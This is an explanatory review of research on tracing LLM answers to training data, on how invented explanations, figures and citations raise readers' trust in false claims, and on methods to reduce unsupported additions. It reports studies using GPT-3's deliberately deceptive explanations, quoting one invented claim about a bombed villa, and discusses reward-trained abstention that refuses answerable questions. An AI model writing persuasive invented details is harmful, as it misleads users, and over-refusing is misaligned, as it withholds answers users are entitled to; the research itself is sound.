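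OLMoTrace finds the longest passages in an answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the longer ones with less common words and shows up to ten documents for each. A user checking the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, for example, can open a matching document and often find the address of the original web page.

The tool's creators warn that a matching document isn't necessarily a cause of the answer and shouldn't be used as evidence for it. A missing match doesn't rule out a source either, because a model can learn a fact in one wording and state it in another. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables and other identifiers in computer code broke long exact matches into short fragments found in many documents, and the true source no longer ranked first.

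Influence functions estimate a cause instead of looking for matching words. They ask how much worse the model would predict a statement q if developers removed one training passage z and trained the model again. Retraining for every passage is impossible in practice, so the method uses an approximation:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is high when the model predicts a text badly. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss changes when the weights change. H describes how the loss curves around the model's final weights. If reducing the loss on z and on q requires similar changes to the weights, learning z helps the model predict q, and the influence is high.

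The formula for influence functions assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly across various tasks. Later work is more encouraging, but it also shows that the most influential passages often don't contain the fact.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared their influence method, TrackStar, with an ordinary keyword search, using an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages in its training data. The keyword search found a passage that implied the fact among its top ten results for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. The researchers then trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised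 the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for the keyword search's.

A passage can influence a model's answer without supporting it. When the model answered that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the most influential passage was a recording credit for an orchestra from Amsterdam. When it wrongly answered that "Présent" is in English, one influential passage repeated the notice "Sorry, this entry is only available in", followed by lists of languages that included English. Across 1,592 wrong answers, only 7.1% of the influential passages implied the answer the model gave. Many more matched part of the question or answer, such as a name.

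Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such estimates by retraining small models. They removed the Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, along with many that mentioned only one. Of roughly 660 facts the original model had learned, the retrained model lost 261 and still got about 400 right. The test was multiple choice and the filter may have missed some sentences, but many of the correct answers apparently didn't depend on any sentence that stated the fact.

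For each of the 261 facts the model did lose, the researchers looked at the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, and 66% mentioned just one.

### Details with no single origin

If a model gives disease Y a typical prevalence, such as one in 50,000, there may be no original page to find.

ContextCite could still give the user's sentence a high score, because the model would be much less likely to write "50,000" without the words "rare inherited muscle disorder". The score would correctly identify what prompted the figure, but a reader who mistook the score for a citation would think the sentence contained a prevalence. Checking whether the sentence supports the figure would show that it doesn't, so the two results together would identify the figure as an addition prompted by the user's text.

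OLMoTrace would probably match "affects about one in 50,000 people" to documents about other conditions. The user could open these and see that none is about disease Y, but that wouldn't prove the model invented the figure, because the same prevalence might appear in the training data as "20 per million".

An influence function might rank passages about other rare diseases highest, as it ranked text about the Amsterdam orchestra highest for the Munich orchestra. That would be some evidence that the model had supplied a typical value. But if thousands of passages each contributed a little, removing any one of them would hardly change the answer, and a list of the top ten would omit most of what produced it.

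## Do people believe a false claim more when it is elaborated?

Adding a detail to a claim can only lower the probability that the whole account is true. Suppose the probability that supplement X helps people sleep is 0.3 and, if it does help, the probability that it works by raising melatonin is 0.4. The probability that X helps and works through melatonin is then 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. Yet people often judge the fuller account more likely than the bare claim.

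### Why detail might persuade

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and had cared about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

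Two other experiments in the same paper resemble invented explanations more closely, because the added detail was a reason for the event. Each participant also saw only one version, as a chatbot user does. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%). In the other experiment, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. They thought it more likely that he had killed an employee when the statement included a motive, "to prevent him from talking to the police". He could have killed the employee for other reasons,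 so adding the motive made the statement less probable, but it also made the crime easier to imagine.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited*, object that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, in which case choosing the feminist bank teller isn't a mistake. A participant might also take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out that second reading by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the fuller description as more likely. But when they asked how many men out of 100 had had a heart attack, and how many had had one and were over 55, only about a quarter of participants gave a higher number for the second group, compared with about two thirds when the question asked for percentages.

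Another objection is that people judge the speaker as well as the statement. Someone who knows how X works is more likely to describe a mechanism than someone who is guessing. Suppose half the people who recommend X know what they are talking about, and that 80% of those people describe a mechanism, compared with 20% of the guessers. Then:

P(knows | gives a mechanism) = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

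The detail raises the probability that the speaker is knowledgeable from 0.5 to 0.8, so it's reasonable to trust the recommendation more. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann used this kind of reasoning to defend answers like the one about Linda. Andreas Jarvstad and Ulrike Hahn later tested two of the theory's predictions and confirmed neither, so the theory may not explain what people do in these experiments.

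This rule is still sensible with people, but it fails with a language model that gives a mechanism whether or not it has any basis for one. If the model does so 80% of the time in both cases, the formula gives 0.5, and the reader learns nothing from the detail. A reader who applies the rule anyway will trust the model too much.

Explaining a claim can also raise belief in it. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined an outcome and then judged it more likely. In one, participants read a patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have done something specific, such as joining the Peace Corps. They then judged it more likely that the patient had done it, even if they had known from the start that the event was hypothetical. Koehler proposes that people have to treat a claim as true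 for a moment to explain it, which makes the alternatives harder to see. Thinking about an alternative outcome tends to reduce the effect.

The participants in those experiments wrote their own explanations, whereas a chatbot's user reads one. Reading takes less effort, so it might have less influence. It might instead have more influence, because the model can supply facts the reader might not have thought of.

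Experiments with AI text measure several outcomes. A review by two researchers at the consultancy Analysis Group and a colleague separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (using it in a decision), according to the firm (Analysis Group, 2026). An explanation could affect one of these without affecting the others.

### Longer explanations

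Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of explanations. They showed 179 people exam and trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The wording also expressed low, medium or high confidence.

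People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. The Bayes factors for these two comparisons were 25 and over 100. A Bayes factor of 25 means that the data are 25 times as likely if explanation length affects confidence as if it doesn't. A large Bayes factor is strong evidence of a difference, but the difference may still be small.

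Long explanations didn't help people spot wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, people would have rated the right one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, where chance is 50%. The models' internal probabilities would have been higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time.

The researchers scored only the answer, so they didn't count a false explanation as harmful if the answer was right. In one question, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and the right answer is that they then have the same velocity. GPT-3.5 gave that answer, but one of its short explanations was that velocity is "conserved in collisions", which is true of momentum but not velocity. A participant who believed this explanation would have got the question right but learned something false about physics.

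Stated doubt also had a strong effect. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence regardless of the model or type of question. Readers respond to warnings in the text, but an invented mechanism usually comes without one.

### Explanations of false claims

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system's wrong verdicts with and without an explanation. Each of 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw the system's verdict, and could then change the rating. The verdict was wrong about half the time. One group saw only the verdict, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and the other also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

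The team obtained the deceptive explanations by giving GPT-3 a headline and having it complete a sentence such as "This is TRUE because…", then selecting the best. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), lists them. To the false headline "Putin Bombs Biden-Owned Villa in Ukraine", GPT-3 added in one sentence that the *Moscow Times* had reported at least four bombs hitting a named highway in June, near a village where Biden had a villa.

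The published regression gives these average ratings after feedback:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points compared with a correct one, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.25. (The paper's figure of 0.32 also includes the slight fall in belief that explanations caused when the label was correct.) With only a wrong label, people still found true headlines a little more believable than false ones, but when an explanation was added, they found the false ones more believable.

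Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because they changed people's ratings more. The larger change may not show this, because an honest explanation had less to change if people's first ratings already leaned toward the correct answer.

Explanations made no difference in a parallel experiment with 610 people and trivia statements. A wrong label alone raised belief in false statements from 2.29 to 3.48, and adding an explanation left it at 3.47. Some explanations included invented figures that might be expected to persuade, such as "The Empire State building has only 44 elevators". The researchers suggest that people care less about trivia and accept a verdict without reasons. The result counts against the idea that elaboration always makes a false claim more convincing.

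*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) did find an effect with factual questions. The researchers gave 308 Americans eight yes-or-no or two-option questions each, with answers from an imaginary AI system called Theta that was right half the time. The answers came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, including the wrong ones. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

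| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points when there were no sources and by 8.7 points when there were. The 8.7-point increase cancelled most of the reduction in agreement that the sources had produced.

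When Theta gave no explanation, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what people already thought. This limited how much an explanation could increase agreement, and its effect might be larger when a false claim is surprising.

The explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65.3% of people wrote a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% when it gave an explanation. People rated ChatGPT's justifications for wrong and right answers almost identically, at 5.51 and 5.52 on a 7-point scale. For someone reading about supplement X, the drop in questions may matter more than a few points of extra agreement, because "How do you know it raises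 melatonin?" is the question most likely to reveal that the explanation was invented.

### Two-sided explanations

If explaining a claim makes the alternatives harder to see, an explanation that includes them should do less harm. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates who knew some science but mostly couldn't solve the problems, and assigned 25 to each of five conditions. Each person judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

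One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw R1's reasoning trace (the text it wrote while working on the problem), a summary of it, an argument for the answer written afterwards by another model, or arguments for and against the answer. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
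|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The paper's table doesn't support its abstract's description of traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative". The bare answer had the highest false trust. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the trace carried some information. Their judgements were correct 60.4% of the time, the same as with two-sided explanations. Only the argument for the answer increased acceptance of wrong answers, by just 3.8 points.

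People accepted wrong answers least often when they were given two-sided explanations, 7.3 percentage points less often than when they were given the bare answer. That is promising, but chance could easily produce the difference, because each percentage comes from about 100 judgements and the gap is roughly one standard error. The drawback is that people also accepted fewer right answers with two-sided explanations than with a one-sided argument.

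Participants rated 83.0% of the one-sided arguments as helping them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But R1 wrote only the traces, which it produced while solving the problems. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments later without having solved the problems, so they had no connection to how R1 reached its answers.

A model could also invent details on both sides of a two-sided explanation. For supplement X, it might balance the invented melatonin mechanism against an invented risk of morning drowsiness. The reader might become less sure that X works, which would be an improvement, but would have two unsupported claims to remember.

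### What citations do to trust

Models often attach citations that don't support the claim, so it matters whether readers notice. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccinations. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Reference links raised trust and willingness to share the answer. Trust was the same among people who saw valid links and those who saw broken, invalid or hallucinated ones.

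Li and Aral found that people trusted the same text more when it was presented as ordinary search results than when it was presented as AI output. Coloured highlighting that showed how confident the AI was reduced trust, even when it marked confident passages as well as doubtful ones. This suggests that some readers treat any mention of uncertainty as a bad sign, which gives companies a reason to provide links but not confidence levels.

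Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links found by searching for the answer, while others got random links taken from other people's questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about cooking. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though by less. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

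The two studies had different results on whether bad links work as well as valid ones. One possible reason is that participants in the ChatGPT experiment could see a link's address by hovering over it, and an address about cooking is obviously wrong for a question about the moon. A broken link can look fine until someone clicks on it. When a citation leads to a real page on the right topic that doesn't contain the claim, the problem should be even harder to notice, but neither experiment tested that case separately.

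Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Those who checked more often tended to trust the answers less, but doubt could have led them to check, so this doesn't show that checking reduced trust.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, sources made people 10 points less likely to agree with a wrong answer that had no explanation. The links there led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't click and 19.5% when there were no sources. People who click may be more careful in general, so the pages may not explain the whole difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked.

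A cited source can therefore help readers spot a false claim or just make it look supported, depending on whether the page contradicts the claim and whether anyone opens it. An invented figure for melatonin levels is hard to catch because the cited page may not mention it, and a reader has to go through the whole page to be sure.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested whether notes on what an answer is based on help readers decide which answer to trust. They showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question, one based on better sources or covering more of the topic, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then saw each pair again with truthful notes, such as a list of supporting passages or a statement that the answer "has no traceable origin". They preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them.

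That is a large change, but the notes nearly stated which answer to choose, and the workers had just judged the same pair without them. Also, six workers supplied 60% of the data. The workers' comments are more useful for understanding invented details. Workers often trusted an answer more because it gave specific examples, whether or not they were factual, and some preferred the weaker answer because it named practical resources.

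### Many claims at once

The largest body of evidence on dense factual claims comes from political conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. The researchers randomly assigned prompts with different persuasion strategies and compared the average number of claims models made under each prompt with participants' attitudes afterwards. Models were more persuasive under prompts that led them to make more claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

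The last result doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model pushed to supply many facts may run out of accurate ones and start inventing others, with lower accuracy as a side effect. Even so, the conversation that most convinces a reader may also contain the most errors.

Random assignment makes this better evidence than an ordinary correlation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. A prompt that asks for more facts can also change a model's tone and the quality of its arguments.

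*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a more direct intervention. When the researchers restricted how much the AI could contribute to a conversation, its persuasiveness fell to the level of the human experts. Humans who made more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, so the pattern doesn't seem to be limited to AI. But the restriction reduced both the amount of text and the number of claims, so it can't show which of them mattered.

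These experiments measure attitudes to political issues, where one more argument can be a good reason to change one's mind. Changing an attitude is different from believing a false factual claim, such as that X raises melatonin. Someone could reject every claim in a political conversation and still change their attitude, or believe an invented statistic without changing sides.

### Details that give an error away

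Elaboration also gives readers more to check. In one of Kim and colleagues' questions, Theta was asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and wrongly answered "yes". It then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at just under half. A reader could reject the answer from these figures alone, which a bare "yes" would not have included.

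Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers with these explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. They agreed with 73.2% of wrong answers that had no explanation, averaged over those with and without sources. The contradictions arose naturally and appeared in only three questions, so something else about those questions could explain part of the difference.

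This protection may not help much against the details language models usually add, because a model tends to fit later details to earlier ones. Kim and colleagues also expected that most people could notice the contradictions, since the explanations were short and needed no special knowledge. Readers could easily miss a contradiction in a long medical answer.

Explanations that don't fit the claim may be less convincing. GPT-3 explained the false headline that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce by quoting a remark about Hillary Clinton being a third Obama term, which has nothing to do with a divorce. In Danry and colleagues' regression, people rated false headlines about 0.23 points lower when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. But each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations accompanied different headlines.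 The Obama divorce story may be less believable than the others regardless of its explanation.

Knowing the subject usually seems to help people judge AI answers. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they could solve each problem before showing them the AI's answer. When people said they knew the answer, 21 to 33% of the AI answers they accepted were wrong, depending on the condition. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, 44 to 54% were wrong. Some of these groups were small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

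However, Danry and colleagues found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation. The researchers suggest overconfidence as the cause, but participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation could have made them feel well informed. Neither experiment tested practising experts. A test of reflective thinking didn't predict who would resist deceptive explanations of headlines, which suggests that thinking carefully does little to make up for not knowing the facts.

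### A mechanism, or just more words?

None of these experiments with AI text separates the effect of an invented mechanism or figure from the effect of the length it adds. Steyvers and colleagues controlled length, but their longer explanations also contained more reasons. Danry and colleagues and Kim and colleagues compared an explanation with no explanation, so content and length changed together. The political studies count claims without separating mechanisms from figures, dates or other details, or claims that the model's source supports from those it doesn't.

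Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, asked 322 people to judge explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations included irrelevant information about the brain. People preferred longer explanations and those with the brain information, and each preference remained after the researchers accounted for the other. This suggests that a scientific-sounding mechanism can appeal to people apart from the length it adds. But participants rated how satisfying the explanations were, and someone can find an explanation satisfying while doubting the finding it explains. The findings also weren't false claims that the researchers wanted participants to reject.

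A direct test would show each participant the same false claim, "Supplement X improves sleep", followed by one of four additions, each about 20 words long. The additions would be an explanation that X works by raising evening melatonin, an invented figure for the share of users who sleep better, a rewording of the claim, or true but irrelevant background, such as where melatonin is made. Participants would then rate how likely X is to improve sleep, without rating the explanation itself. If the explanation or the figure raised belief more than the rewording and the background did, length couldn't account for the difference.

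## What reduces unsupported additions, and at what cost?

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. A one-line warning made models elaborate on fabricated medical details about a third less often. However, asking a small model to label each question before answering made its answers less accurate. Other remedies apply before, during or after writing, or in training. Most of them lose some correct statements along with the invented ones.

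### Checking the source first

A system can check whether the source is sufficient before the model writes anything. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label their datasets, but for this check they chose FLAMe, a cheaper model that agreed with human labels 87.8% of the time. FLAMe can't read long texts, so they split each context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole as sufficient if any piece was. That rule could fail on a document like the first bixonimania preprint, because the piece with the abstract would probably pass even if the admission that the paper was a hoax was in another piece.

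Declining every question that fails the check would lose many correct answers, because models often get such questions right. Joren and colleagues therefore had a small separate model decide whether to answer or abstain, using the sufficiency label and the main model's confidence in its answer. Among the questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 2 to 10%, depending on the model and dataset. The increase doesn't show that the sources supported more of the answers, since a model can answer correctly from its training.

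### Abstaining below a threshold

A system can also draft an answer, estimate how likely it is to be right, and show it only if the estimate is above a threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, measure the result with two numbers:

coverage = answers given ÷ questions asked

risk = wrong answers given ÷ answers given

The share of questions a system answers and its accuracy on those questions can each be misleading alone. A system that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, but right answers to less than 5%. A system that answers 80% of questions with 90% accuracy gives right answers to 72% of all questions and wrong answers to 8%.

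The table shows the trade-off for one model, Qwen3-8B, on trivia questions. The first two columns are published results at different thresholds, and the other two follow from them.

| Coverage | Risk | Right answers per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.0% | 3.1% | 446 | 14 |
| 60.2% | 5.8% | 567 | 35 |
| 76.7% | 13.4% | 664 | 103 |
| 79.1% | 14.8% | 674 | 117 |

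Raising the share of questions answered from 60% to 79% adds 107 right answers and 82 wrong ones. That might be acceptable for trivia questions but not for drug doses. A strict threshold doesn't guarantee a low error rate. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the same method answered only 17% of the questions and still got 19% of those wrong.

The confidence estimates came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. A probe takes little compute to run but needs a set of answers already labelled right or wrong. Semantic entropy doesn't need labels, but the model has to answer each question several times. Asking the model how sure it is would be simpler, but *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence is unreliable. Some models also answer every question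 even when the prompt lets them skip, as two did in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026).

Zhang and colleagues gave the models no documents, so their thresholds control how often answers are wrong, not how often they are unsupported. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies the same method to verdicts on scientific claims, where the model has evidence to read. In either setting, a threshold based on semantic entropy would miss an invention that the model repeats every time.

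### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding changes how the software chooses each token. The model makes two predictions, one with the source in the prompt and one without it. Each prediction gives every possible token a logit, a raw score that the software converts into a probability. The method then combines the two:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × logit with the source − a × logit without the source

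The setting a controls the strength of the correction. Suppose a report says that researchers don't know how supplement X works, and the model has to complete "The mechanism is". With invented logits and a = 1, the calculation is:

| Next word | Logit with the source | Logit without it | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unknown" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| "melatonin" | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0 |

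Ordinary decoding favours "melatonin" despite the report, but the adjustment makes "unknown" the more likely answer. If these were the only two options, the probability of "unknown" would rise from 38% to 82%.

A word's score increases if the source raises its logit and stays the same if the source has no effect on its logit. This can harm answers that need background knowledge, because a wrong word that appears in the source can outscore the correct word the model would have produced without the source.

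Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, measured this with six models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. When passages contradicted what the models had learned, context-aware decoding raised the average score from 60.3 to 68.1 out of 100. When passages agreed, the score fell from 74.7 to 72.6, and 12.2% of previously correct answers became wrong. In one case, the correct answer "111" became "two". The losses tended to be larger when the model was more likely to give the same answer without the passage, as the formula would predict.

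A thin source creates a different problem because it can make a word more likely without supporting it. Suppose the source says only that disease Y is a rare inherited muscle disorder, and the user asks how common it is. The words "rare" and "inherited" might raise the logit of "one in 50,000" from 1.0 to 3.0, while "unknown" stays at 3.5. Ordinary decoding would favour "unknown". With a = 1, the invented prevalence rises to 5.0 and overtakes "unknown", which remains at 3.5. The passages Lee and colleagues used contained answers, so their tests don't show how often this happens.

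Some versions adjust the correction's strength automatically. AdaCAD, for example, bases it on how much the two predictions differ. In Lee and colleagues' tests, AdaCAD avoided the loss on ordinary passages but gained only 3.2 points on contradictory ones. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) lists other versions that use the model's confidence or turn the correction off for some tokens.

Most chatbot users can't apply any of these methods themselves. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) proposes a related method that raises the scores of tokens the source supports. The paper notes that the method needs access to the logits, so it is hard to use through a company's programming interface.

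### Checking and revising the answer

Lee and colleagues avoided most of the damage by checking each answer before trying to correct it. Their system first has the model answer normally and keeps any short answer whose words appear together in the passage. Otherwise, it generates up to two replacements, using context-aware decoding and a related method. It rejects a replacement if it matches the answer the model would give without the passage and the passage better supports a different answer.

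This method raised scores by 12.5 points on contradictory passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones. It made only 4 of 24,639 correct answers on ordinary passages wrong. It used 1.71 times as many tokens as a normal answer, compared with 1.18 times for context-aware decoding alone.

Matching words is a crude test of support. If someone asked how many patients slept better on supplement X, the answer "30" would pass just because that number is in the source. Still, word matching worked better here than asking the model to check its own answer or using an entailment model. Both often accepted an answer from the model's memory when the passage gave a different one.

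For longer answers, the system needs to check each claim, then delete or mark the unsupported ones. Deleting them from the supplement answer would leave "About 13% of patients slept better." The faithfulness score would rise from 0.25 to 1, but the user would get no explanation and might not realise that the source lacked one. A better revision would add that the report doesn't show whether X caused the improvement.

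The benefit depends on the detector. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) compares detectors on summaries from RAGTruth. Its precision and recall figures let us estimate how many good summaries each detector would flag for every 100 bad ones in the collection.

| Detector | Bad summaries found, out of 100 | Good summaries flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt | 97 | 216 |
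| TrueBrief, 3 billion parameters | 77 | 164 |
| RAG-HAT, a trained detector | 59 | 18 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained for the task | 54 | 30 |

GPT-4 Turbo flagged almost every summary that contained unsupported content, but more than two thirds of the summaries it flagged contained none. RAG-HAT was usually right when it flagged a summary, but it missed about two in five of those with unsupported content. These figures are for whole summaries, not single claims. Newer detectors may do better.

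Lakara and colleagues also had models detect errors in their own summaries. Precision fell from 0.93 for the smallest model to 0.48 for the largest. They take this as a sign that a more faithful model's errors are harder to detect. But precision also tends to fall when there are fewer errors to find, and the share of bad summaries fell from 76% to 31%. The share of good summaries wrongly flagged, calculated from the published figures, rose from about 17% for the smallest model to 57% for the middle one, then fell to 33% for the largest.

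Deleting the claims that an imperfect checker flags removes some supported claims and leaves some invented ones. Suppose an answer has eight supported claims and two invented ones, and the checker catches 70% of invented claims but also flags 10% of supported ones. After deletion, an average of 7.2 supported claims and 0.6 invented ones remain. The supported share rises from 80% to 92%, and the answer has 22% fewer claims. If the checker's errors are independent, both invented claims are deleted only 49% of the time.

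Marking the flagged claims instead of deleting them would keep all ten, so a false alarm would give the reader some doubt about a supported claim but wouldn't remove it. However, the reader would have to deal with the marks, and more than a third of them would be on supported claims.

Deleting an invented figure can also leave behind others derived from it. If the system removes an invented prevalence of one in 50,000 but misses the estimate of 6,800 American patients that the model calculated from it, readers can't see where the estimate came from. A second check of the revised answer might catch it.

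### Training models to add less

Lakara and colleagues trained models to prefer faithful summaries. They had a language model alter good summaries by replacing names and other details with false ones, then paraphrasing some sentences and inserting unsupported information. They trained on each pair of summaries with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the good summary and less likely to write the altered one.

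The table shows the share of statements in each model's summaries that GPT-4o judged to be supported. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means training on the good summaries alone.

| Model size | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

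The bad examples helped the two smallest models. For the larger two, ordinary fine-tuning worked equally well, so we can infer little from this result about the much bigger models behind popular chatbots.

The bad examples also had to resemble the good ones. When the researchers replaced the lightly altered summaries with heavily altered ones, the smallest model scored 0.71 instead of 0.77, slightly below its score before training. They suggest that a model can learn to imitate the good summaries' style without learning to be faithful.

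Training for faithfulness can also reward a model for saying less. A summary with one supported claim scores 1 for faithfulness, while a summary with nine supported claims and one invented one scores 0.9. Lakara and colleagues found that shorter summaries tended to score higher, so they chose models by the average of faithfulness and completeness. If the one-claim summary scored 0.2 for completeness and the ten-claim summary 0.8, the fuller summary would score higher overall, with an average of 0.85 against 0.6. In their experiment, preference training slightly lowered completeness for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and raised it for the other three.

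Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. One such method, TruthRL, gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a simple alternative: training the model only to answer correctly, then having it abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. When a probe was used to estimate confidence, the alternative's error rate on the questions it answered was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, with the same share of questions answered. It did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

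TruthRL also refused too often. On average, the original model had correctly answered about 16% of the questions that TruthRL declined. The proportion of mistaken refusals was nearly the same with a threshold based on semantic entropy, so TruthRL's training gave little advantage in deciding when to abstain.

Researchers disagree about how well developers can control abstention through the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* calls the abstention reward a direct and effective control, and reports that moderate rewards reduced errors without severe losses, especially in larger models. But when Zhang and colleagues varied TruthRL's abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5, coverage changed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. The two studies used different sets of questions, which may explain some of the difference. Developers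 can also change how often a finished system abstains by adjusting a threshold, without retraining the model.

*KARL* (2026) also criticises existing abstention rewards for causing too many refusals and lowering accuracy. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent this in search agents by making the reward depend on the question. Declining earns a basic reward of 1 − p, where p is the model's estimated ability to answer the question, so the reward is 0.1 when p = 0.9 and 0.9 when p = 0.1. The reward is reduced if the model refuses too often overall.

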